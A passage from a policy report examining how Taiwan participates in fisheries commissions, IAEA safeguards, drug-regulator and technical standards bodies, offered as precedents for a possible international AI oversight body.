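The next major push for reform came from outside the commissions. On 1 October 2015 the European Commission gave Taiwan a "yellow card", a formal warning under the EU's law against illegal fishing. The Commission criticized weak fisheries laws, penalties too small to deter owners and poor monitoring of distant vessels. A "red card" would have closed the EU market to fish from Taiwanese boats.

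Taiwan passed a distant-water fisheries act in 2016, with much heavier fines, and strengthened its tracking of vessels. The EU withdrew the warning on 27 June 2019, almost four years after issuing it. Some of Taiwan's domestic rules now follow the commissions' texts closely. For example, a Ministry of Agriculture regulation for tuna vessels takes its definition of the fishing area from the WCPFC convention.

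Complaints continued after the laws improved. SeafoodSource noted that in 2021 the American ocean agency NOAA named both Taiwan and China in a report on illegal fishing. The EU had judged whether Taiwan had a working system of control, and some Taiwanese boats could still break the rules under such a system.

### How much the format explains

If decision rights made a government more willing to comply, Taiwan's fleet should have complied better in the Pacific than in the Atlantic. The commissions' records cannot show whether it did, because they do not grade compliance on a common scale. The IOTC's assessments also cover only members and cooperating non-members, so Taiwan's absence from its list of offenders in May 2026 is not evidence of good conduct.

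Laundering also complicates the comparison. If a boat catches bigeye in the Atlantic and declares it as Indian Ocean fish, the offense is missing from the Atlantic commission's figures, and the false declaration distorts the Indian Ocean commission's. A clean record in one ocean may therefore partly reflect false reports in another.

Differences in stocks and markets explain the 2005 episode better than format does. Atlantic bigeye was overfished, so Taiwan's excess catch left less for other fleets that were also under limits. Much of the catch went to Japan for sashimi, and Japan, an ICCAT member, could close its market. A similar excess of a cheaper or more plentiful fish would probably have drawn a milder response, whatever Taiwan's status.

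Full membership does not guarantee compliance either. At the IOTC, Sri Lanka exceeded its yellowfin limit for 2024, and Sudan did not report whether it had kept to the rules. China exceeded its 3,785-tonne bigeye limit for that year by 510 tonnes, although the committee was waiting for the 2025 figures before judging its compliance.

### Data, rules and enforcement

Format makes less difference to information sharing than one might expect. Taiwan sends catch data to all four commissions, including the IOTC, which gives it no seat, because scientists need the figures to estimate how many fish are left. The IOTC also publishes its meeting reports and most of its papers, so Taiwan can read them without being a member. But Taiwan has less opportunity there to explain its own data or question anyone else's.

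Format matters most for technical standards, which in fisheries are mainly catch limits and rules on gear and reporting. Taiwan helped adopt the WCPFC's founding convention and has been able to take part in every decision since. It also votes on southern bluefin quotas. In the Atlantic it can speak but not vote, and in the Indian Ocean governments debated how to count its quota without giving it a say.

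Compliance checks work under several formats. Observers and joint port inspections operated under ICCAT even though Taiwan was not a member. Under the WCPFC convention, the captain of a Taiwanese vessel must let authorized officers from any member board and inspect it, whether or not their government recognizes Taiwan. The authority of Taiwan's own officers over other countries' boats is less clear. Ying-Ting Chen notes in *Fishing Entity Enforcement in High Seas Fisheries* that the difference between states and fishing entities leaves some ambiguity over enforcement on the high seas.

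## Nuclear safeguards: inspection of a non-member

The tuna commissions that deny Taiwan a vote still let its officials or experts attend meetings. Taiwan has had no seat at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1971, but the agency's inspectors visit its nuclear sites in most months of the year. They apply safeguards, which are accounting rules and inspections meant to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. This arrangement is the closest precedent for how a proposed AI inspectorate modeled on the IAEA could deal with Taiwan. It was severely tested, because Taiwan spent about two decades secretly trying to develop the ability to build a nuclear bomb.

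### Two agreements that outlasted the seat

Two safeguards agreements stayed in force after Taiwan left the IAEA. *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 1969) contains the older one, which covers a research reactor that Taiwan was buying from Canada. Taipei promised not to use the reactor, its fuel or anything produced in it for any military purpose. Canada could report its shipments to the IAEA separately, which gave the agency a second set of figures to compare with Taipei's. The agreement lapses only when safeguards have ended on the reactor and all the material listed with it.

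The other agreement has a third party, the United States. Under a 1955 cooperation agreement, the United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear material and equipment and kept the right to check how Taiwan used them. The IAEA took over the checks in 1964. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) contains the agreement that replaced the 1964 arrangement. The agency's director general signed it with the Republic of China and the United States on 6 December 1971, six weeks after the UN expelled the Republic of China's government.

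| Party | What it owes | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | No military use of listed items; notice of arrivals, normally within two weeks; cooperation with inspectors and legal immunities for them | Continued American nuclear supplies; copies of the inventories; arbitration of disputes |
| United States | No military use of plutonium and other fissile material that Taiwan sends it; joint notice of shipments; suspension of its own right to inspect | Copies of the inventories; notice of any breach; its right to inspect back if the IAEA cannot do the job |
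| IAEA | Safeguards on everything listed; up-to-date inventories; notice of breaches to both governments | Access to sites and information; its own figures for plutonium made in Taiwan stand until the parties agree |

The United States' suspended right to inspect makes it a guarantor. If the IAEA's Board of Governors decides that the agency can no longer ensure the peaceful use of an item, the item comes off the inventory and the United States regains its right to inspect it. The agency may also tell the United States what it knows about the item. Taiwan therefore could not escape inspection by falling out with the IAEA, since it would then face American inspectors.

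The arrangement also depends on the United States. It lasts as long as the cooperation agreement or a successor, and any of the three parties can end it with six months' notice. Even then, the IAEA would keep its safeguards on plutonium already produced in Taiwan until it formally ended them. Neither agreement makes IAEA membership a condition, so Taiwan's departure did not breach either one.

### Relations that are officially not between governments

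After Beijing took over China's seat, the IAEA began to call its relations with Taiwan non-governmental, but Taiwan's duties are still those of a government. The published agreements are with "the Government of the Republic of China", and only a government can make a power company open its records or give foreign inspectors legal immunity.

In practice the IAEA deals with Taiwan's nuclear regulator, now called the Nuclear Safety Commission. The regulator has kept an expert at Taiwan's unofficial office in Austria since 1995 to work with the agency, according to the commission's page *IAEA*. When the IAEA wanted wider access in 1998, the two sides exchanged letters instead of signing a new agreement. The United States also stopped recognizing Taipei in 1979, so for most of its existence the trilateral agreement has bound a government that neither of the other parties treats as the government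 of a state.

The label probably made the inspections easier for Beijing to accept, but Beijing also had a strong interest in them because it did not want Taiwan to have a nuclear bomb. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the US-based Institute for Science and International Security's summary of its book on the subject, describes limited exchanges of information between China and the United States about Taiwan's nuclear activities. Beijing gives up little by keeping Taiwan out of the World Health Assembly, but it would have lost a safeguard against a Taiwanese bomb if it had kept nuclear inspectors out of Taiwan.

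### One safeguards cycle

A cycle begins when American fuel reaches Taiwan, and Taiwan and the United States jointly declare it to the IAEA. They report its composition, form and quantity, the dates of shipment and receipt, and the sender and recipient. The agency has 30 days to add the fuel to the inventory or reply that it cannot apply safeguards. Because the two report together, Taiwan could hardly understate a shipment without American help.

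The operator then keeps accounts for the material, much as a bank does for money. For each part of a plant, inspectors can work out over a given period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Taiwan has to report how much it has produced, and the IAEA can check the calculation. A power reactor's fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, so a missing one is easy to notice. A plant that dissolves or grinds fuel is harder to check because small measurement errors add up. The agency compares any gap between recorded and measured amounts with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

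Inspectors visit to check whether the accounts match what is on site. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan* lists 108 person-days of IAEA work between July 2024 and June 2025, at three power stations, the national atomic research institute and a university. Inspectors checked physical stocks, compared buildings with their declared designs and made six unannounced inspections. In May 2025 they checked the design of the research reactor, which had closed 37 years earlier. More than a third of the person-days in the first half of 2025 went to installing and servicing equipment rather than to inspection in the ordinary sense.

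At the end of the year, the agency's staff compare the declarations with the inspectors' results, satellite images, public sources and information from third parties. They follow up any inconsistency, then publish a conclusion.

### Wider access and a footnote

Accounting shows whether declared material is where it should be, but reveals little about undeclared laboratories. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which a government gives the agency more information and lets inspectors into more places. Taiwan accepted the same measures in its 1998 letters, earlier than most IAEA members, as the Nuclear Safety Commission points out. Inspectors used this wider access three times in the twelve months to June 2025, twice at the research institute and once at National Tsing Hua University.

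The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) gives Taiwan the agency's best result. For 74 states, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. A footnote to the number 74 reads "And Taiwan, China." For another 107 states, including 62 with the same agreements in force as the 74, the agency could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Under a without-prejudice clause in another footnote, the names in the document imply no opinion on anyone's legal status. The IAEA was still using the Taiwan footnote in 2025.

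The favorable conclusion about Taiwan is an exception. The IAEA normally reserves it for states that have both an Additional Protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in a country. Taiwan's two agreements are of an older type that covers only listed items. Three states, including India, still have only the older type, and the agency limits its conclusions about them to the listed items.

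The statement does not explain why Taiwan gets the wider conclusion. The 1998 letters are probably part of the reason. Another likely part is Taiwan's 1977 promise to the United States to put all its present and future nuclear activities under safeguards, which it made after inspectors found something wrong at the research reactor.

### What inspectors found in the 1970s

Taiwan's Canadian reactor was the same model as the one that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. The CIA estimated in 1972 that Taiwan's reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. To use the plutonium, Taiwan would also need a reprocessing plant to separate it chemically from spent fuel. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) uses declassified American documents to trace Taiwan's attempts to obtain such a plant and Washington's attempts to stop them.

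By October 1973 Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about a plant. Rudolph Rometsch, who ran the IAEA's inspections, told American diplomats that he was worried about reports of a purchase from France, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Safeguards in ROC*. In 1976 Rometsch inspected the reactor and nearby facilities himself and became more suspicious. The United States protested that September, and Taipei promised in writing to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing".

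The promise did not last through the winter, as American officials learned that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. An American team inspected the institute in January 1977. In March, someone whose name is redacted, most likely an IAEA inspector, told an American arms control official that the spent fuel pond at the research reactor had an exit port that the safeguards did not cover. Fuel rods could have been removed through it without inspectors knowing. Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide the port, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). Inspectors had found no sign that any fuel was missing, and they blamed Taiwan's lack of cooperation more than the design of the safeguards.

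The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) credits the IAEA with a "vital role" in the discoveries of the 1970s. Taiwan volunteered little about its plutonium facilities, so the agency set out to inspect every nuclear site on the island. It also installed extra cameras at the reactor and examined the spent fuel.

Washington used these findings to make demands that went far beyond the IAEA's agreements. In March 1977 it told Taiwan to suspend operation of the reactor, hand over all its plutonium, and give up any activity the United States judged useful for a nuclear explosive. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave in the next month. Taiwan ended the reprocessing deal and closed a laboratory that could have produced small amounts of plutonium. Only a few people at the institute knew that "routine maintenance" was a cover story for the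 reactor's shutdown. The reactor restarted in 1978 on conditions Washington had set out in the State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977).

American officials were soon suspicious again. In mid-1978 a visiting team found signs of secret uranium enrichment at a military research institute whose director had opposed the visit. The State Department's *Follow-Up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) demanded an end to enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work anywhere in Taiwan. Chiang, by then president, complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but gave the assurances within a week. A State Department briefing from about that time found no evidence of a weapons program but recommended watching some of the research closely. The Americans may therefore have been acting partly on guesses about Taiwan's intentions.

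### What they missed in the 1980s

Taiwan resumed weapons work despite its promises. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute in 1985 to develop the ability to produce weapons within three to six months. Taiwan's military did not expect to hold out longer than that against a Chinese attack. The scientists relied on computer simulations and tests with conventional explosives, so there was no missing nuclear material for inspectors to notice. Taiwan was also building a fairly large secret plant to separate plutonium.

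The plutonium was in spent reactor fuel, and its existence was known. The National Security Archive's *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel* records that the reactor discharged 180 spent fuel rods a year and that about 2,000 were in storage. Taiwan had agreed in 1982 to let all of them go to the United States. But while they remained in Taiwan, a working separation plant would have brought it close to having a bomb.

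The decisive information came from Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and deputy director of the nuclear institute. By his own account in the Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, he had been in contact with the CIA since 1982. He left for the United States with his family in January 1988. In *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Cheung attributes the American decision to press for a shutdown to Chang's information. Politics in Taipei also influenced the timing. President Chiang was dying, and the Reagan administration feared that Hau would try to take over the government and order the production of weapons.

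American officials visited the institute soon afterwards and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Burr writes that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there, but that the cell violated Taiwan's earlier promises. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle it, shut down the research reactor and have the new president, Lee Teng-hui, sign another renunciation of weapons research. Taiwan filled the unfinished separation plant with concrete, using 50 trucks and most of the island's daily concrete production. The document titles in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) show that American diplomats spent the spring of 1988 on decommissioning the reactor and moving its heavy water to the United States.

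The IAEA may have confirmed part of this story much later. In 2004 the Associated Press, citing unnamed diplomats, reported that preliminary samples taken by IAEA inspectors pointed to plutonium separation experiments in Taiwan until the mid-1980s. Taiwan's regulator told the Taipei Times that the experiments had ended in the late 1970s and had nothing to do with weapons. If the preliminary results were correct, inspectors found evidence of the experiments about twenty years after they ended.

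### Inspection or dependence on the United States?

Dependence on the United States explains most of Taiwan's compliance in this period. Taiwan needed American enriched uranium for its power stations, American goods for its defense industry, and American support against China. The Institute for Science and International Security calls this dependence the key to the outcome, and the sequence of events supports that view, since Taiwan gave way in 1976, 1977, 1978 and 1988, each time after an American demand.

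The IAEA had little of its own to threaten Taiwan with. If the Board finds a breach, it can tell the government to correct it, cut off the agency's assistance, and recommend that the General Conference of all members suspend the government's membership rights. Taiwan received no assistance and had no membership rights. The Board can also report a breach to the UN Security Council. This was a more serious threat because Beijing has a seat there, but the Board never had to use it.

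Inspection still contributed more than this suggests. Inspectors rather than spies seem to have found the exit port, which gave Washington grounds for its toughest demands. The cameras and fuel checks also made it risky to take rods out of the pond, which may be one reason Taiwan settled for being almost ready to build a weapon. American pressure did not produce lasting compliance until 1988. Three sets of promises in three years did not prevent the secret plant of the 1980s. Compliance lasted after 1988 probably because Taiwan lost the means as well as the permission. It no longer had the reactor, and most of the spent fuel left the island.

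Membership might not have made inspections in Taiwan more effective. The IAEA considers it very likely that Syria, a member, built a reactor without declaring it. When Iran, another member, withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors in 2023, the agency could do little except complain. In Taiwan, the United States acted as guarantor and could make the government comply. Few governments depend so heavily on one ally, so a body that copied the trilateral agreement for another jurisdiction might get the inspections without the pressure that made them effective.

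### What Taiwan gives and gets

As a non-member, Taiwan cannot vote in the IAEA's General Conference or sit on the Board, which decides whether Taiwan has broken its agreements. China has a seat on the Board. Taiwan is also excluded from the agency's technical cooperation program, which provides training and equipment to member states. But Taiwan's regulator holds technical exchanges with the agency about safeguards, and Taiwanese scientists have worked with American partners on permitted research.

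Information flows mostly from Taiwan to the IAEA. Taiwan supplies detailed figures on its nuclear material, and at least once a year the agency sends Taiwan and the United States a copy of the resulting inventory. The inventory is useful for checking the accounts, but it gives Taiwan no general access to what the agency learns elsewhere.

Taiwan also has no part in writing the safeguards rules, but its agreements give it the rights of a party to a contract, which protect it a little when the rules change. If the Board revises the rules, the 1969 agreement changes only with Taiwan's consent, and the trilateral agreement changes only if the governments ask. Taiwan can also take a dispute to binding arbitration and name one of the arbitrators, although it may have to obey the Board's decisions in the meantime.

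The IAEA has better evidence on compliance than any of the other organizations. Its inspectors count Taiwan's nuclear fuel every year, some arriving unannounced, and the agency publishes its conclusion, although it has to put Taiwan in a footnote. By comparison, the Asia/Pacific Group's assessors, who grade Taiwan's controls on money laundering, visited in 2018 and plan to return in 2030.

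## Technical standards and medicines: regulators and companies as participants

Taiwan's nuclear regulator works with the IAEA without a seat there, but its drug regulator is a member of the main body that writes international rules on testing medicines, as is China's. In some technical organizations the participant is an agency, a company or an individual engineer, so the others can work with it without taking a position on the status of its territory.

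### A council whose members are agencies

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines on how companies should test, make and monitor medicines, so they can send much the same evidence to regulators in many places. Regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990, and a reform in 2015 opened it to other agencies. To join, an agency must regulate medicines, have taken part in recent meetings and expert groups, and already apply three basic guidelines. These conditions concern the agency's powers and record rather than the status of its territory.

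The Taiwan Food and Drug Administration (TFDA) had attended ICH events since 2008, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, and became an observer in February 2016. ICH (2018) announced in June 2018 that its Assembly had approved "TFDA, Chinese Taipei" as a regulatory member. Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs thanked the United States for its help.

As at the WTO, China had joined first. FDAnews' *China Joins ICH as Full Regulatory Member, Pledges to Implement Guidelines* reported its admission a year before Taiwan's. At the meeting that admitted TFDA, members also elected China's agency to the Management Committee, which oversees ICH's administration and finances, according to Swissmedic's *ICH Assembly in Kobe, Japan, 2 to 7 June 2018*. The Assembly decides by consensus and votes only in exceptional cases, usually with one vote per member, as described in slides published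 by PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. China's agency could therefore have opposed TFDA's admission and at least forced a vote, but evidently did not obstruct it.

The agency format and the name "Chinese Taipei" probably made TFDA's membership acceptable to Beijing, although American lobbying may have helped. Better relations cannot explain it, because Beijing had already cut off official dialogue with Taipei. Weeks before TFDA joined, the World Health Assembly had met without Taiwan for the second year running.

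TFDA has since joined other groups of regulators, including the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA) in early 2024, again as "TFDA, Chinese Taipei". The coalition's terms of reference (ICMRA, 2026) divide it into full and associate members and specify that the member is the authority itself, represented by its head. TFDA is an associate member, but this lower tier is not a special category for Taiwan, since it also includes the agency of Uzbekistan, an undisputed state. Taiwan is an affiliate member of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, according to *參與2025年第27屆國際醫療器材主管機關論壇(IMDRF)年會系列會議* (林, 2025).

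Taiwan has a higher status than China in the International Pharmaceutical Regulators Programme, which meets alongside ICH. TFDA sits on the programme's management committee. China's agency first attended that committee in November 2024, as an observer, according to *出席113年第二次國際醫藥法規協和會(ICH)及醫藥法規管理者計畫(IPRP)會議* (黃 and 林, 2024).

### How Taiwan's comments got into a guideline

An ICH guideline starts with a working group of experts from regulators and industry. Once they agree on a draft and the Assembly endorses it, each regulator collects public comments in its own territory. The group then revises the text, and only the regulatory members adopt it. Each agency puts the guideline into force under its own procedures (林, 2025, *參加2025年ICH Q2(R2)/Q14專家工作小組臨時會議*).

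TFDA may send one of its experts to each group. In its first year as a member it sent more than 30, the Taipei Times reported. It pays an annual fee of 45,000 Swiss francs.

The clearest record of what TFDA's experts achieve concerns E6(R3), the revised guideline on conducting clinical trials. *出席113年第一次國際醫藥法規協和會(ICH)及其工作組、醫藥法規管理者計畫(IPRP)會議* (祁 and 林, 2024) includes a report by Taiwan's expert in the group working on it. The guideline drew more than 5,000 comments worldwide, including 131 submitted through Taiwan by an association of drug companies and a firm that runs clinical trials. TFDA sorted the 131 and put forward five as major, ten as minor and 18 as corrections of wording. The group accepted four of the five major comments and downgraded the fifth to minor.

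The evidence that Taiwan helped write an international standard comes from its own delegate, who did not list the four changes. Taiwan's comments may also have overlapped with other members' proposals. But the delegate did attend the group's meeting in Fukuoka in June 2024, along with experts from China's agency and the WHO.

Taiwanese drug companies find it harder to participate in ICH. 祁 and 林 concluded that ICH's rules probably prevent Taiwan's industry association from joining as an industry member. Taiwanese companies could instead ask the international drug makers' federation, IFPMA, to nominate their experts. IFPMA may appoint one expert and one alternate to each working group, and attends the Assembly without a vote (IFPMA, 2024).

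TFDA has not yet proposed a guideline of its own. Under rules agreed in 2024, a member can suggest up to three new topics a year if it finds another member to sponsor each one. Several regulators and industry groups had asked TFDA to co-sponsor their proposals, but it usually waited until a topic had been approved before sending anyone. In May 2025 ICH suspended new proposals for a year because it already had too many groups.

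TFDA has also not won a place in the council's leadership. In June 2024 the elected regulators' seats on the Management Committee went to China, South Korea, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. At the suggestion of Japan's regulator, TFDA then considered the committee that runs MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms used for reporting side effects. It stood for election in May 2025 and lost to China and Saudi Arabia. According to *出席114年第一次國際醫藥法規協和會(ICH)及其工作組與國際醫藥法規管理者計畫(IPRP)會議* (祁 and 梁, 2025), TFDA's delegates thought their application had been thin and planned to improve it for the next election, about three years later. Politics may also have cost TFDA votes, but the delegates did not report this.

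### How many guidelines are in force in Taiwan

No good public count shows how many guidelines Taiwan applies compared with other members. The best evidence is a survey that ICH commissioned in 2024. It covered 64 guidelines, 19 regulators and 26 drug companies, according to Citeline's *ICH Guidelines*. *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that TFDA was one of ten newer members in the survey. The results for the ten are given as ranges, so they don't show TFDA's own score.

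| Group | Guidelines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten newer members, including TFDA | Tier 2: five, mostly on safety reports and the format of applications | 40–100% in force and followed; nine of the ten reached at least 80% |
| Ten newer members, including TFDA | Tier 3: the remaining guidelines | 5–95% in force and followed; seven of the ten reached at least 50% |
| Five founding and standing members | A selection from Tier 3 | 86–100% in force, but only 28–86% followed |

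These figures are from GMP Publishing's *ICH*. TFDA is probably among the nine agencies that applied at least four of the five Tier 2 guidelines, but its position in Tier 3 could be almost anywhere. Even ICH's founding members do not follow all the guidelines they have formally put into force, so having a guideline in force does not show that an agency follows it.

Individual cases suggest that Taiwan is sometimes slow to adopt ICH guidelines. Slides from the Taiwan FDA (TFDA) show that in mid-2024 it was still issuing drafts of E10, a guideline on choosing control groups in clinical trials that ICH had completed in 2000. TFDA published its final version within the next year. M13A, a more recent guideline, sets out how to test whether a generic tablet delivers the same amount of drug as the original. By May 2025 the American, European, Swiss, British and Japanese regulators had put it into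 force. The others had not finished, including TFDA, even though Taiwan had an expert in the group that wrote the guideline.

黃 and 林 attribute much of the delay to a staff shortage. Before issuing each guideline, the TFDA translates it into Chinese, adapts it to domestic practice, has specialists check it and asks the public for comments. Reviewers may use the English text in the meantime, so a late translation does not prove that Taiwan was ignoring the guideline.

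### One standards body per country

The agency route is not available at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which admits one standards body per country. Taiwan's standards bureau is not a member, so Taiwan has no delegation of its own through ISO in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEC has its own national committees, so Taiwan's status there could differ, but searches found no reliable account of that status or of any Taiwanese vote in SC 42 through the IEC.

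SC 42 has published standards on AI terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, calls it the most active and established international body in this field, but also describes it as slow, usually revising its standards every five years. Its standards are voluntary, though governments can make them binding by referring to them in law. Taiwan can buy and adopt them like anyone else. A Taiwanese company with an American subsidiary might also get an expert onto the American delegation, but that expert would represent the United States.

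Fort suggests three groupings through which government AI safety institutes could help write standards. The first is the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration at the 2024 AI summit. The second is the United States and China, perhaps with those signatories, and the third follows SC 42's membership. None of them includes Taiwan. Fort rates the third highly for legitimacy, which by her definition requires involving all the relevant countries. That rating seems too high for chip standards, given Taiwan's absence.

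APEC's sub-committee on standards includes Taiwan's standards bureau. In 2025 the sub-committee discussed AI and how to help small companies take part in international standard-setting, according to 李, 蔡 and colleagues (2025) in *出席2025年APEC標準及符合性次級委員會第2次會議及相關研討會*. But its members mostly report on their own projects and do not write technical standards together.

Some other standards bodies do not use national delegations. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, has no formal membership, and engineers join its mailing lists and meetings as individuals. IEEE, an engineers' association, also writes AI standards with individuals and companies. Taiwan's engineers can propose a text in these groups without anyone first having to decide what to call Taiwan. However, open entry does not produce balanced participation, and Fort notes that participants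 in IEEE's work are disproportionately based in the United States.

### A Taiwanese-led standard for chip factories

SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, is the best example of what companies can do by this route. Its standard E187 sets minimum cybersecurity requirements for the machines in a chip factory. Ransomware forced TSMC to stop some of its production in 2018, and Lapedus reported in *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* (2020) that the industry was working on two standards in response. Intel and the software company Cimetrix led one, on keeping malware out when new equipment is installed. TSMC and Taiwan's government-backed Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) led the other, which became E187.

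According to SEMI, Leon Chang of TSMC and Ares Cho of ITRI led the task force that drafted E187. TSMC's head of information security chaired the Taiwanese committee above it. Under SEMI's usual procedure, the technical committee's members around the world vote on a draft, and the local chapter handles their objections. SEMI published E187 in January 2022. It was the first international standard whose development SEMI's Taiwan office had led.

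The standard covers operating systems, network security, protection of individual computers, and monitoring. For example, a supplier must scan a machine for malware and deal with known weaknesses. The first version applies to equipment that runs on Windows or Linux. Suppliers and buyers can negotiate the details, and SEMI later approved work on a checklist that suppliers can use to assess themselves.

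E187 was SEMI's second best-selling standard in both 2022 and 2023, according to Cho in *Expanding on Taiwan's SEMI E187 Development*. A company may buy a standard without following it, so certificates are better evidence of use. DIGITIMES's *SEMI releases cybersecurity reference architecture for semiconductor manufacturing environment* reported the first two certified companies, and Industry Asia Pacific's *Semiconductor networking meets E187 cybersecurity standard* describes network equipment that the testing company SGS has since certified. There seems to be no public figure for the share of machines that meet the standard, in Taiwan's fabs or elsewhere.

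Taiwan's economics ministry also promoted E187 with TSMC, and on 23 March 2026 the Administration for Digital Industries set up a certification scheme with SEMI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Semiconductor equipment cybersecurity standard certification scheme SEMI E187*. The digital minister, Lin Yi-ching, told TaiwanPlus in *Taiwan Sets New Cybersecurity Standards for Chip Suppliers* that "we require all manufacturers" in the chip supply chain to meet certain security standards. It is unclear whether a supplier that ignored E187 would break any law, but the supplier could lose TSMC as a customer.

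Companies cannot avoid the state-based system entirely. A proposed major revision of SEMI's E187 would follow IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Taiwanese companies would help write the revision, but the series it would follow comes from the IEC's national committees.

### Computer emergency teams

Computer emergency teams help organizations deal with cyberattacks and warn others about them. The global forum FIRST and the Asia-Pacific group APCERT both admit teams rather than states. Taiwan's TWCERT/CC belongs to both. In APCERT, it uses the label "Chinese Taipei" and works alongside China's national team.

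Teams in such groups typically tell one another about newly found software flaws, fake websites and computers that attackers are using. They also hold joint exercises. A team in Taiwan that traces an attack to a server in Malaysia can write to the team there without going through the two foreign ministries. Searches found no record of how many alerts Taiwan's teams send or receive, or how quickly other teams reply, so it is unclear how much this channel is used.

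### Can companies and agencies be relied on?

One objection to letting companies write standards is that they will write them to suit themselves. TSMC had an interest in E187, because it buys the machines and its suppliers have to secure them. This does not make the requirements bad, since infected equipment endangers every chipmaker. But E187 is an easy case, and TSMC might have been much less enthusiastic about a standard that required it to disclose its own output.

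ICH partly guards against this by allowing only regulators to adopt its guidelines, which companies help to draft. SEMI's members come mainly from the industry, and public officials have no similar final say over its standards.

Another objection is that an agency cannot bind its government, just as the companies that signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026 could not bind theirs. TFDA can promise only what its budget and Taiwan's drug laws allow. This limit matters little at ICH, where the main duty is to issue and apply guidelines, as drug regulators ordinarily do. It would matter much more if members had to admit foreign inspectors or stop exports, because a drug regulator does not control visas or customs.

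E187 shows that a government may back a standard once companies have shown that it works. But the government did so by choice, and a later government could withdraw the certification scheme without breaking any promise to another country.

### Information, standards and compliance

The main information benefit of ICH membership is that TFDA's experts see a guideline while the group is still drafting it, months or years before the public consultation. In 2024 ICH added a rule that participants must keep confidential information secret even after they leave, so members evidently see some material that outsiders do not. The meetings also give TFDA regular contact with other regulators. In June 2024 TFDA and Japan's regulator presented their joint scheme for reviewing new drugs, and others asked about the details.

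The evidence on technical standards is stronger than the evidence on any UN agency or FATF. Taiwan's drug agency got four major comments into a clinical-trials guideline, and TSMC and ITRI led the writing of a standard for chip equipment. Neither contribution helped Taiwan get a vote in SC 42.

These arrangements are weakest at checking compliance. ICH's secretariat emails its members twice a year to ask which guidelines they apply. The 2024 survey found that the agencies' answers mostly matched drug companies' experience, but nobody inspected the agencies. For an E187 certificate, an independent laboratory may test a supplier's product, but it doesn't test the security of the factory that uses it.

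## Palestine and Kosovo: admission by vote and names with a footnote

Taiwan's drug regulator joined the medicines council without anyone having to decide whether Taiwan is a state. Palestine and Kosovo have faced that question more directly. Neither has chip factories or AI developers that an AI safety body would need to oversee, but each has tried a route that Taiwan has not used in recent decades. Palestine won admission to UN agencies as a state, over American and Israeli objections. Kosovo and Serbia agreed that Kosovo would attend regional meetings under a name marked with an asterisk and a footnote.

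### An observer at the UN, a member of UNESCO

In April 2024, the United States used its Security Council veto to block Palestine's bid for full UN membership. Palestine has been a "non-member observer state" since 2012, when the General Assembly upgraded it from an observer "entity". It has a standing invitation to take part in the Assembly's work, as the Vatican does, but no vote on resolutions. The UN Charter does not mention observers. The practice of granting observer status began with Switzerland in 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership in the United Nations and Its Specialized Agencies* (2014).

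No country has a veto at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. A state outside the UN can join if UNESCO's Executive Board recommends it and two-thirds of the members voting agree. UNESCO (2011) announced that the board had backed Palestine by 40 votes to 4, with 14 abstentions. On 31 October 2011 the full membership admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. HuffPost UK reported that the United States, Israel, Canada and Germany voted against, France voted in favor and the UK abstained.

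The abstentions mattered because UNESCO does not count them as votes. Palestine won 88% of the votes cast, but only 62% of the 173 members that took part voted in favor. If abstentions had counted as votes against, the application would have failed.

Palestinian leaders wanted wider recognition of their statehood. The United States held that statehood should come from negotiations with Israel, and a US official later called Palestinian applications to join agencies "premature and counterproductive", according to *US weighs UN funding cuts after Palestinians join agencies*. The Kohelet Policy Forum (2024), a conservative Israeli think tank, argues that the harm from this strategy outweighs the benefits of funding the organizations involved.

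### What admission cost UNESCO

Two American laws then stopped US payments to UNESCO. Section 414 of a 1990 act bars funds for the UN, or any of its specialized agencies, if it gives the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) "the same standing as member states". Section 410 of a 1994 act, as recorded in the U.S. Code, is broader and bars contributions to any "affiliated organization" of the UN that grants "full membership as a state" to a group without "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood".

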